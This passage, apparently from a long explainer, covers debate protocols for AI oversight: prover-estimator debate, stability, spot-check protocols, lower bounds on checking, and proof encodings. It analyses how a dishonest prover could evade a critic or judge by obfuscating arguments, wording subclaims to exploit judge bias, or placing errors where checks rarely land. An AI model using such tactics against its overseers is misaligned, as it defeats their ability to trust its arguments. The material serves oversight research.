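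The method works only if the critic can make problems with known answers and the prover cannot tell them apart from the real ones. For example, if the critic's primes were noticeably smaller than those behind RSA-2048, the prover could admit ignorance about the planted number and keep bluffing about the real one.

Some problems don't allow planting at all. One example uses hashes, the fingerprints that servers use to compare their records. Nobody can predict the hash of a text without computing it. The problem is to find, for a given text x, an addition w such that the hash of x and w together is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w quickly. But to plant a solution, the critic would have to find some x and w that together hash to that value, which is as hopeless for the critic as for everyone else.

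Planting becomes easy if the problem is changed slightly, so that the task is to match a given fingerprint and the fingerprint can be anything. The critic then picks w at random, computes its fingerprint and sets that as the target. The post tentatively suggests that this works because the critic can now choose the output, but it doesn't give a general rule for which problems allow planting.

The post also considers a trick that would let the critic always know an answer to the question it asks. The critic picks a problem and a possible solution at random. If the solution works, the critic asks the original question. If it fails, the critic asks the reverse question, which the failed solution answers. Suppose the question is whether a network has a route between two points of length at most 10. If the critic's random route has length 14, it asks whether there is a route *longer* than 10 that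 never visits a point twice. But finding short routes is easy, while finding long ones is NP-hard, so an honest prover that could answer every original question might fail the reverse ones.

The natural way to plant an error in a proof, changing one step of a correct proof to make it wrong, might not give a fair test. The changed step is likely to conflict with the lines around it, whereas the errors that survive in real proofs fit in well enough to fool careful readers. A prover could therefore find every planted error and still be unable to find the one in its own argument.

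An honest prover can lose if the judge counts the copy's answer of "I don't know" against it. The prover might know the factors of one particular number, perhaps because it multiplied them itself, and be unable to factor any other. Failing to factor the planted number is evidence against it only if the two problems are equally hard *for that prover*. A reply in the same discussion concedes that nobody had yet found a useful way to define this similarity in difficulty, and that without such a definition the protocol has no proof that it works.

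## Letting the critic give probabilities instead of naming the error

The critic in the RSA-2048 debate loses because it has to choose an interval and can't say that it doesn't know which one to choose. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, lets the critic (their "estimator") express that uncertainty by giving every subclaim a probability. The prover then has to pick out a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the error, the critic wins.

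### The rules, round by round

Before the first round, the prover says whether the claim is true, and the critic gives a probability that it is. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover gets a small opening reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The prover says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
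2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims, using an agreed rule for deriving the claim from them.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can link them, for example by saying that exactly one of two halves contains an error and that either is equally likely.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the marks into an answer for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it receives this answer minus the critic's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse, and if it said "about right", nothing.
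5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

After the last split, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and this ruling replaces the random draw. The prover must supply the disputed step without seeing the rest of the debate, so that its answers at this level all come from one consistent proof.

Step 4 checks whether the critic is consistent. Suppose the critic gives a claim a 20% probability, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply the claim is 90% likely. A prover that said "too low" receives, on average, 0.7 times the weight of that round.

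The game is zero-sum, and the weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. With d splits, the opening reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), the first check has weight 1/ρ^d, and the judge's ruling has weight 1.

### How thinly an error can spread

A critic might call a true claim false and hide the lie by being only slightly wrong about each of many subclaims. ρ measures how well this works, which depends on how the subclaims support the claim.

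Let z* be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that derives the claim's answer from theirs. The critic's probabilities describe a random set of answers z. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of assigning the probabilities,

P(zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*) ≤ ε for every subclaim i implies P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρε.

The critic's error about the claim is at most ρ times its largest error about a subclaim. ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask.

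The standard example is a claim that holds if most of the published studies on a subject support it. Suppose 200 of 300 studies support the claim. They stop being a majority only if at least 50 of them, a quarter of the 200, are wrong. A critic that wants to call the claim certainly false can therefore say that 50 of the 200 are wrong without saying which, giving each supporting study a 75% probability of being right. It can't give every supporting study a higher probability and still be certain that the claim is false. An error of 1 about the claim requires an error of at least ¼ about some study, so ρ is 4.

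The value of ρ depends as much on the margin of support as on the rule for combining subclaims. Li and colleagues give an example in which 50 of 99 papers support the claim, so a single mistake reverses the majority. The critic can then call the claim false while giving each of the 50 papers a probability of 98%, and ρ is 50. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, one mistake always makes it false, and ρ is q.

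Stability puts a number on Barnes and Christiano's idea of an argument that is robust to a few errors.

### Why lying doesn't pay the critic

If the judge in the 300-study example can rule directly on any one study, there is only one split. With ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1/16, the consistency check has weight ¼ and the judge's ruling has weight 1. The table gives an honest prover's average reward with each of three critics when the claim is true.

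| What the critic does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Calls the claim 20% likely, then each supporting study 80% likely | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |
| Calls the claim 20% likely, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |

The lying critic can give probabilities for the studies that match its lie about the claim, and the judge's ruling will then expose it. Or it can give honest probabilities for the studies and fail the consistency check. Either way it loses 0.2125, while an honest critic loses only 0.0625. The same reasoning holds over many rounds, because each later reward is large enough to outweigh what the critic gained by lying earlier.

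This requires the weights to grow fast enough. Suppose a true claim needs all of 20 subclaims, so ρ is 20, but the weights still grow by 4. A dishonest critic calls the claim false and each subclaim 95% likely. It loses nothing at the opening, passes the consistency check on average and loses 0.05 when the judge rules, which is less than the 0.0625 an honest critic would have lost.

### Why lying doesn't pay the prover either

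Now suppose the prover lies, again claiming that RSA-2048 is prime because none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor. If, as far as either debater can tell, the two factors are equally likely to be in any two of the intervals, the critic gives each interval a 99.8% chance of containing no factor.

The prover must now say which of these numbers is wrong, and in which direction. If it picks an interval and says "too low", it gains 0.002 in the 998 cases out of 1,000 where the interval has no factor, and loses 0.998 in the other two. The gains and losses both total 1.996, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" is no better. The critic has avoided the hopeless guess that lost it the earlier debate, even though it hasn't found the factors. To gain on average, the *prover* would need to know something about where they are.

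The general argument depends on indistinguishability, an idea that Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted from work by Cynthia Dwork and others. They use a set of tests, each of which takes a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and the critic's probabilities, and outputs a score. The critic's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test, the average score for the true answers differs by less than some small number δ from the average score for answers drawn from the critic's probabilities. The tests include anything that can be computed efficiently with the help of the prover's own strategy.

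If a prover could gain reward by saying "too low" about certain subclaims, it would itself be a test that tells the two apart. If no such test exists, the prover can gain at most about 2δ per round. Its only other reward is the opening one, which it collects about as often as its answer to the original question is right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such a critic exists by describing how to build one. The procedure starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test can still distinguish the critic's probabilities from the truth, the procedure corrects them slightly in the direction the test indicates, then looks for another test. The number of corrections is limited, and the finished critic is just the list of corrections.

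Each correction needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so nobody could build the critic this way for a hard problem, even though the finished critic doesn't need those answers. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the search for a faster construction among its open problems. It suspects that no general one exists, and asks for either a proof of that or natural assumptions under which a fast one would work. In practice, a developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good critic.

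The critic must also have access to whatever the prover knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain summary of the protocol, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the critic doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same heuristics, as when they are copies of one model, and that the critic should be able to see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the critic can't counter.

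### The two guarantees and what they cost

The revised theorem covers questions drawn from some distribution, each n bits long. Its completeness half concerns an honest prover that can split the claim stably and can answer every subclaim that might come up. Such a prover earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, whatever the critic does and however much computing power it has.

For soundness, choose any prover and any small number η. Then some critic keeps the prover's average reward below

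a/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and its subclaims are too hard for anyone to answer. The critic is a circuit whose size is of the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², and each gate may consult the prover's strategy.

So in principle the critic has a winning strategy that takes a feasible amount of computation, but that amount depends heavily on q and η. The factor 2^(3q) arises because the critic has to track every combination of answers to the q subclaims. It is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The majority example illustrates stability, but its 300 studies would make the factor 2⁹⁰⁰, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. The theorem treats q as a fixed small number.

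Completeness and soundness compare the payoffs of honest and dishonest provers, but they don't determine how two trained debaters will play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other will choose its best reply. The prover must commit first because the critic in the soundness proof is built from that prover's strategy.

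They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% when ε is 1%. The result requires that stability and the honest prover's ability to answer the subclaims each hold for all but a fraction ε of the questions. It also requires that η and the remaining room for improvement in each player's strategy be no more than about ε/ρ^(d+1). A developer could use the prover's average reward to check training, since a low reward would show that training had not produced a reliably honest prover.

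Li and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the revision, point out that this result is weaker than theorists had wanted. The critic's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way, and training is easier when honesty is a player's best strategy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee is also an average over questions. That may be enough for training a model to be honest, but a mathematician usually wants to know whether a particular proof is correct, and the theorem allows the critic to be badly wrong about it.

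All of this assumes that the judge's rulings are correct. Commenting on the summary, Charlie Steiner asked about a judge who is biased against claims with a negative tone. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could word them in ways that make the judge's rulings inconsistent. The critic would then lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting itself. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and said that such biases could make the full argument unsafe even if someone checked every branch.

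### An attempt to train the debaters

Training may not find such an equilibrium, and the one direct test so far had a poor result. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to debate multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. They updated the critic in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so that the critic had time to adapt to each version of the prover. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the judge.

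Neither debater clearly improved. With the smallest model, at one billion parameters, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate between three-billion-parameter models, the critic gave nearly every subclaim a probability of about 50%, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. A run with an eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations and was no more successful.

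Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the game and what gradient-based training can learn, and don't regard it as a refutation of the theory. They also argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't really settle whether they are right, because the models were weak, the debates were shallow, and none of the arguments was deliberately obfuscated. They also trained the critic to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims rather than to maximise its payoff in the game. The result shows that training can fail to find an equilibrium that exists in theory, but it is little evidence about strong models debating mathematics.

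### The error in the first version

The theorem described above is the repaired version of the main theorem. The original version, from June 2025, relied on a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found the fault, repaired the proof and became co-authors.

The old definition required ρ to be less than 1, so that the error about the claim would always be smaller than the errors about the subclaims. It covered only critics whose probability for each subclaim stays close to the truth *whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims were*, but a critic doesn't have to behave like that. In the example with 300 studies, it could say that there is a 1% chance that all 200 supporting studies are wrong and a 99% chance that all of them are right. Each study's probability is then off by one percentage point, and so is the claim's, so the error has not shrunk.

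The old definition excludes this critic because, given that one study is wrong, it assigns probability 1 to the next being wrong too. The revised definition includes critics that link their errors in this way, so ρ is at least 1 for any claim that depends on its subclaims, and errors can grow from level to level. The rewards have to grow with the errors, and an honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with every extra level, which is a serious drawback for long proofs.

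### A valid proof with a million steps

The earlier proof has 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and the prover splits it into halves 20 times. Here, every step is valid and the prover is honest. Each claim needs both of its halves, so ρ is 2.

The critic begins by saying that the proof is certainly invalid. When the prover splits the proof, the critic says that one half contains an error and gives each half a 50% chance of being valid. The prover picks one half and splits it, and the critic again divides the chance of error evenly between the two parts.

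| Splits so far | Steps in the part under debate | Critic's probability that it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 2 | 262,144 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 99.9999% |

These probabilities are perfectly consistent with each other, so the prover gains nothing on average from the consistency checks. At the end, the critic assigns a probability of 1 − 2⁻²⁰ to a single step being true. The prover says this is too low, the judge confirms that the step is valid, and the prover gains 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth. An honest critic would have given up half as much, 2⁻²¹, which is exactly the minimum the theorem guarantees.

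So the honest prover comes out ahead, and the theorem holds. But this tiny gain has to exceed whatever a dishonest prover could get, and soundness allows up to η. If η is 0.001, a prover that is always wrong might earn about two thousand times as much as the honest one is guaranteed. To rule that out, η has to be below 2⁻²¹, which makes 1/η² more than 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion. Even leaving out every other factor in the theorem's formula, the critic then needs about four million times as many operations as the proof has steps. Requiring 95% correct answers at equilibrium would multiply the number of operations by another ten thousand. Writing out the proof and having the critic read it would take much less computation.

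These numbers are calculated from the theorem. The formula gives a sufficient size, up to an unspecified constant, and a cleverer critic might manage with less. But the difference in reward between honest and dishonest play is also too small to be useful in training. In prover-estimator debate, that difference is no larger here than the one-in-a-million chance that a critic picking halves at random finds a single false step.

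By the same formula, the critic's work grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the full tree has q^d endpoints, so for deep debates the protocol saves work only if ρ² is less than q. A two-thirds majority, with ρ = 4, meets this condition when each claim has more than 16 subclaims. Even then, because of the factor 2^(3q), the protocol saves work only if the whole argument is enormous. A claim that needs all its subclaims has ρ = q, so it never meets the condition.

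### Correct proofs that lose

The protocol therefore rejects some correct long proofs whether the developer makes the rewards grow as fast as the proof's ρ requires or more slowly. In the first case, the honest prover's gain is too small to detect. In the second, the critic profits from calling the proof invalid, as it did in the example with 20 necessary subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this, saying that they need stability "only for usefulness, not safety". An honest critic can still defeat an unstable argument that is wrong, so the protocol errs by rejecting good arguments, not by accepting bad ones. They also think it reasonable to distrust an argument that would fail if one judgement in it were slightly off. Scientists who combine many studies already check whether their conclusion holds when they leave one out.

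That is a good defence for a claim about economics or medicine, but in mathematics nearly every proof would fail if one step were wrong, and nobody considers that a flaw in the proof. The defence also works only if the critic has enough computing power to make η small. With any critic that would be feasible to run on the million-step proof, the bound on a dishonest prover's reward is too loose to guarantee safety. And AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

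Barnes made a similar objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes read stability as excluding any argument in which errors can build up, such as "a proof which requires all the steps to be correct". Barnes was commenting on the first version, with ρ below 1. The revised definition admits such proofs, but with the drawback just calculated, so the objection still stands.

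Barnes also argued that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, in which the judge can't tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. A critic can give every step a high probability and the whole a low one, whether the proof is the correct one about the primality test or the bogus one about RSA-2048. The rule that makes the bogus proof fail therefore also counts against the correct one. Barnes had always seen this as a problem of completeness, since one can get soundness simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

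To tell the two apart, a protocol would have to use a difference between the debaters' positions. Someone who understands primality testing can quickly tell whether a lemma about it is true, and so would know which branch to follow if the proof had a flaw, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes hoped for rules that could detect whether the debaters' understanding matches the structure of the argument.

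The other hope is that obfuscation seldom matters in practice, because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find but perhaps rare, and acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is stable if each judgement has enough independent evidence, but safety then depends on that evidence really being independent.

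Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said the next step was better experiments, since most later studies of debate had been too small to detect obfuscation. Irving also said that, under the theory, an honest argument must be stable and compact, and the prover must know the answer to every subclaim. Without that last condition, one could make almost any problem look stable by rewriting it in terms of quantities that nobody can compute.

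Jacob Pfau replied that even if Barnes had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, most other people had not, and the result should be significant news to them. Pfau was unsure how often stable arguments exist, and proposed a test from mathematics. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. Because they are debating what the textbook's proof uses, not whether a proof is correct, a dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof that uses unusual techniques. The arguments would therefore have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

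## Why a chain of necessary steps resists spot checks

In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks with every split, and after a million necessary steps almost none of it is left. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues present a protocol that removes several other weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. They also prove that no protocol can avoid the shrinking reward if it treats the judge as a black box, meaning it can ask the judge questions but can't use anything about how the judge answers them. Both results depend on how likely a spot check is to find an error.

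### Choosing what to check

In the example with 300 studies, the prover relies on 200 of them, and at least 50 of those must be wrong if its claim about the majority is false. A critic that picks one of the 200 at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. A proof with 10,000 steps may have just one false step, and a critic that checks one step at random then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

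Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule that derives a claim from subclaims. Take the prover's answers to the subclaims, and call a set of subclaims a *sensitive block* if reversing all the answers in it would reverse the answer to the claim. Any 50 of the 200 studies form a sensitive block. The critic doesn't know which block is wrong, so it has to give some attention to all of them. It gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and keeps the total as small as possible while every block gets at least 1:

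minimise Σ tᵢ, where the tᵢ in each sensitive block B add up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. The critic then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, so it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim from whichever block is wrong.

This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are weighted sums. Each linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. The partner of the critic's program describes someone who is trying to hide errors, and gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more:

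maximise Σ w_B, where the w_B of all the blocks containing any one subclaim add up to at most 1.

Dividing these weights by their total gives a probability distribution over blocks. Whichever block is drawn, the claim is wrong, but each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. This is why ρ also measures stability. Formally, Li and colleagues define ρ by the hider's program and derive the critic's weights from its dual.

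To confirm a value of ρ, it is enough to find a solution to each program with the same total.

| What the claim needs | Hider's weights | Critic's weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two halves | 1 on each half | 1 on each half | 2 |
| All of n steps | 1 on each step | 1 on each step | n |
| A majority of 300 studies, with 200 in favour | 1 on each of four separate groups of 50 | 1/50 on each study in favour | 4 |
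| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | 1 on each paper in favour | 1 on each paper in favour | 50 |

In general, if a claim rests on m subclaims and e of them must be wrong to overturn it, ρ is m/e. A single false step overturns a proof, so each step is a sensitive block by itself and the critic can't give any step a weight below 1.

The weights matter most when some subclaims are more important than others. Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of 300 studies and also needs a certain definition to make sense. The critic gives the definition a weight of 1 and each of the 200 studies offered as support a weight of 1/50, for a total of 5. It checks the definition a fifth of the time and has at least a 1 in 5 chance of finding an error of either kind. If it chose evenly among the 201 items, its chance of finding a faulty definition would be 1 in 201. Chen and colleagues, whose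 protocols have a single prover, assume that no small fraction of wrong answers can change the result. This claim doesn't meet that condition, because one faulty definition overturns it, but its ρ is still low.

*On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) relates ρ to the number of questions a checker needs if it may choose them at random. Certainty requires many more questions. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (Ben-David, Hatami and Tal, 2016) explains that a set of answers proves a result only if it includes at least one member of every sensitive block. For the 300 studies, such a set needs 151 answers, whereas a single check has a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie.

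ρ also depends on which answer the prover defends. If the prover says that a proof is *invalid* because step 6,214 alone is false, the only sensitive block is that step. Then ρ is 1, and one check settles the matter. A prover that says the proof is valid has n steps to defend.

### How the protocol works

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of levels d and an upper limit for ρ. The prover answers the original question, and each round then goes as follows.

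1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers all of them. If the rule doesn't turn those answers into the prover's answer for the claim, the prover loses.
2. The critic works out the fractional block sensitivity of the split. If it is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using its weights. The prover's answer to that subclaim is the subject of the next round.

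After d rounds, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

The critic only has to understand how the argument fits together well enough to calculate the weights, without deciding whether any subclaim is true. An honest prover can't lose if it can answer every subclaim and keep every split below the limit.

Now suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is false. Let B be the set of subclaims it answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would produce the true answer to the claim, which is the opposite of the prover's. So B is a sensitive block, and the critic's weights on it add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the critic picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover then has another false answer to defend, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the probability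 that the prover loses is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

To make this probability useful, the developer runs the debate many times. The chance that k debates all miss the lie is at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ᵏ, which falls below 1% when k is about 4.6 × ρᵈ. For a question of length n, running on the order of ρᵈ log n debates makes the chance of a miss shrink like a negative power of n. An honest prover never loses, so a single loss shows that the prover lied.

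The prover must not be able to predict the critic's choice, or it could put its errors elsewhere. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) proves a related result about provers that hand over a finished certificate and answer no questions. For a simple majority vote over Q answers, spot checks can work if the checker has a secret key that hides which answers it will examine. If the checker has no secret and makes no random choices, and the public setup is short, the number of answers it examines has to grow in proportion to Q.

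### A million steps and a million pieces of evidence

When the prover halves the proof with 2²⁰ steps 20 times, ρ is 2 and the critic in effect picks a half at random at every split. It reaches a single false step on average once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, debates, so ρᵈ equals the number of steps. For a 99% chance of finding the false step, the developer would need about 4.8 million debates, each ending in a ruling by the judge. The judge could instead check every step once, with about a fifth as many rulings and no risk of missing the error.

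Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. If the prover splits it into 1,024 parts and then splits one of those into 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024 and d is 2, so ρᵈ is again 1,048,576. Lowering the limit for ρ doesn't help either, because with a limit below 2 the prover loses at the first split of every proof, including the valid ones.

Spot checks do work on a sloppy proof. If 1,000 of the million steps are false, a random check finds one about once in 1,000 tries. Spot checks are weakest against a proof with a single mistake, which is the kind a careful prover is most likely to produce.

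The second argument has three levels. Each claim depends on a majority of 99 pieces of evidence, 66 of them in favour. Overturning that majority takes 17 errors, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints, close to the number of steps in the proof. But ρᵈ is at most 4³ = 64, so a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and 293 debates are enough to expose it 99% of the time.

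Counting the prover's work makes the saving smaller. The prover must answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims in each debate, or about 87,000 over 293 debates, though fewer if it reuses its answers to the top-level subclaims. That is still less than a tenth of the tree, and the saving grows as the tree gets deeper.

The judge also has to be very reliable. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, independently each time, an honest prover has a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293 debates. The developer would then have to look at how often the prover loses, because a single loss would no longer prove that it lied.

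Spot checks can succeed without a critic on computations that tolerate a few wrong answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single prover carrying out computations that consulted a handwritten-digit classifier between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ times. The checker returned the prover to a saved state before each question, so that no answer could depend on the other questions. The checker needed a median of about 76 calls to the classifier, while running the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The protocol's chance of accepting a wrong result was at most 2⁻⁴⁰. This was a small test with a simple classifier in place of a human judge, but it shows that the number of checks need not grow with the size of a computation if a small fraction of wrong answers can't change the result. A proof with a million necessary steps doesn't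 meet that condition, because a single wrong step can invalidate it.

### How it compares with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols handle the same arguments, those with a low ρ. In the newer one, the prover commits to an answer for every subclaim, and the critic deals with its uncertainty by choosing at random instead of stating probabilities.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
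|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | The prover | The critic, at random |
| What soundness covers | The average over many questions | Each question separately |
| How an honest critic plays | In a way that depends on the prover | The same way against every prover |
| How the work grows with depth | Roughly as ρ²ᵈ | Roughly as ρᵈ |

The newer protocol gives any false claim, however rare or strange, at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of being exposed in each debate, but for the million-step proof that minimum is only one in a million.

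The third row of the table matters for training because the critic no longer has to adapt whenever the prover changes. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training much more stable, though their paper is theoretical and includes no training runs. "Dominant" is slightly too strong for the critic, because one that knew where the error was would do better to go straight to it than to choose at random. They actually prove that an honest critic catches any dishonest prover with high probability, given enough debates.

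The newer protocol also requires less computation. It avoids the factor 2^(3q) in the size of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' critic, and it saves work whenever ρ is well below q, even if ρ² is not. For the million-step proof, it replaces trillions of operations with millions of debates, which is a large improvement but still more work than reading the proof.

### Why no other protocol does better

A cleverer choice of questions can't be relied on to find the false step sooner. Suppose that all 1,048,576 steps are valid, and that a checker asks the judge to assess 100,000 of them and always accepts the proof. However the checker chooses its questions, it must ask about some step at most about 9.5% of the time. Now suppose that the judge would call this step invalid, but that the prover sends exactly the same messages as before. At least about 90.5% of the time, the checker never asks about the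 changed step, so it receives the same messages and answers as before and accepts an invalid proof.

Li and colleagues extend this argument to any tree of claims. The hider's weights supply the errors. For a single split, they give a way of choosing a sensitive block at random so that no one subclaim is in it with a probability above 1/ρ. Repeating the choice at each level gives a set of endpoints that reverses the original claim, and any one question has at most a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of landing in that set. A checker that asks m questions therefore behaves differently with a probability of at most m × ρ⁻ᵈ. If it has to be right with probability at least 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false, then

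m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For the million-step proof and 99% reliability, m is at least about 1.03 million. For a three-level tree with ρ = 4 throughout, the minimum is about 63. The protocol uses 293 rulings, so there is little room for improvement in that case.

The checker in this theorem is the judge and an honest critic working together. It can see the whole tree and talk to the prover for as long as it likes. It still needs ρᵈ questions, so changing the order of turns or adding rounds can't help. But the result depends on three assumptions.

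The most important assumption is that the judge is a black box. The checker can find out how the judge would rule on a step only by asking, and it can't infer anything about the other rulings from the answer. Many mathematical questions aren't like this. In the debate about RSA-2048, the critic could show that some interval contained a factor without examining any intervals, because a primality test uses known laws of division.

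The questions at the ends of the tree also have to be different from one another, because one ruling answers every copy of the same question. Proofs often reuse lemmas, so they can have far fewer different steps than endpoints. If each of 20 results uses the one before it twice, writing out every use would produce more than a million endpoints, but the judge would need to check only about 20 different arguments.

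The bound describes the worst case. Any checker that asks too few questions fails on some arrangement of errors. The theorem doesn't imply that every error, or even a typical one, is hard to find.

A similar limit applies without a critic. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) studied computations that consult a random function, whose values nobody can predict. They proved that a checker facing a single prover can't verify all such computations unless the number of times it consults the function itself grows in proportion to the computation's length. This holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds, and even if it only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

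### One ruling and a million checks

The lower bound counts the critic's questions as well as the judge's, so it does not contradict the three-move protocol, in which the judge rules on a single step however long the proof is. To choose that step, the critic first checks every step in the proof, judging how the judge would rule on each.

| A proof with 1,048,576 steps | Rulings by the judge | Steps checked by the critic |
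|---|---|---|
| The judge reads everything | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| The critic reads everything and names a step | 1 | up to 1,048,576 |
| The critic halves at random, for 99% reliability | about 4.8 million | 0 |

This exchange works well for proofs of moderate length. If a model takes a second to check a step, a thousand copies can check a million steps in under 20 minutes, and a mathematician has to check at most one of them. For a trillion-step proof, the same thousand copies would need about 32 years. When every step is necessary and the critic has no idea where the error is, recursive debate saves no work overall, although it was meant to help with arguments too long to write out and check.

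The limit applies most directly to debates about whether a particular proof is valid. A prover that only has to defend the *theorem* can look for a different argument that has a lower ρ or is much shorter.

### What a critic with insight could do

Suppose a critic can rank the million steps by how suspicious they look, and the false step is in the top 1% nine times out of ten. By checking only those 10,486 steps, the critic will find the error 90% of the time. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because for any ranking there is some proof whose error is near the bottom of it.

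Whether such proofs turn up in practice depends on where the errors come from. The First Proof referees found that AI systems tended to rush the hardest step, so a critic looking for honest mistakes can start there. A prover trained to beat that critic would learn to make its mistakes elsewhere. If the two are copies of one model, the prover can also predict the critic's ranking. But a prover can't always choose where its errors go, because a false theorem may have only a few plausible wrong proofs, and all of them may fail at the same difficult point.

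Insight would be even more useful in a recursive debate, where 20 correct choices are enough to reach a false step among a million. Barnes and Christiano found physics arguments in which they saw no easy way to make those choices. The lower bound implies that the knowledge needed to make them must come from understanding the subject, because no general method of questioning the judge can supply it.

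Li and colleagues leave open how a protocol might use that understanding. Their critic only samples, although in practice it could probably solve the same problems as the prover. They suggest that a better protocol might let the critic use this ability to exploit the prover's computational limits. The alternative is to relax the assumption that the judge is a black box.

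## Adding redundancy so that errors show

One false step among a million is hard to find because it doesn't change the other steps. If the prover had to write the proof so that a single false step caused errors throughout most of the text, a reader could find an error almost anywhere they looked. Computer scientists have known how to write formal proofs this way since the early 1990s.

### An encoding that spreads an error

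In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed how to rewrite a formal proof, making it somewhat longer, so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen parts of it. The amount to read grew with a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. A year later, the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem reduced it to a fixed number of bits. The theorem covers every problem in NP, including whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million steps. If such a proof exists, some encoded text always passes the check, and otherwise every text fails with probability at least one half. Twenty repetitions therefore bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a million.

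The encodings use polynomials. Take the list 1, 4, 9. The curve y = x² has these heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. To encode the list, write down the curve's height at every whole number x from 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime 101. Now change the 4 to a 5. The only polynomial of degree at most 2 through 1, 5, 9 is the straight line y = 4x − 3. The difference between the two is

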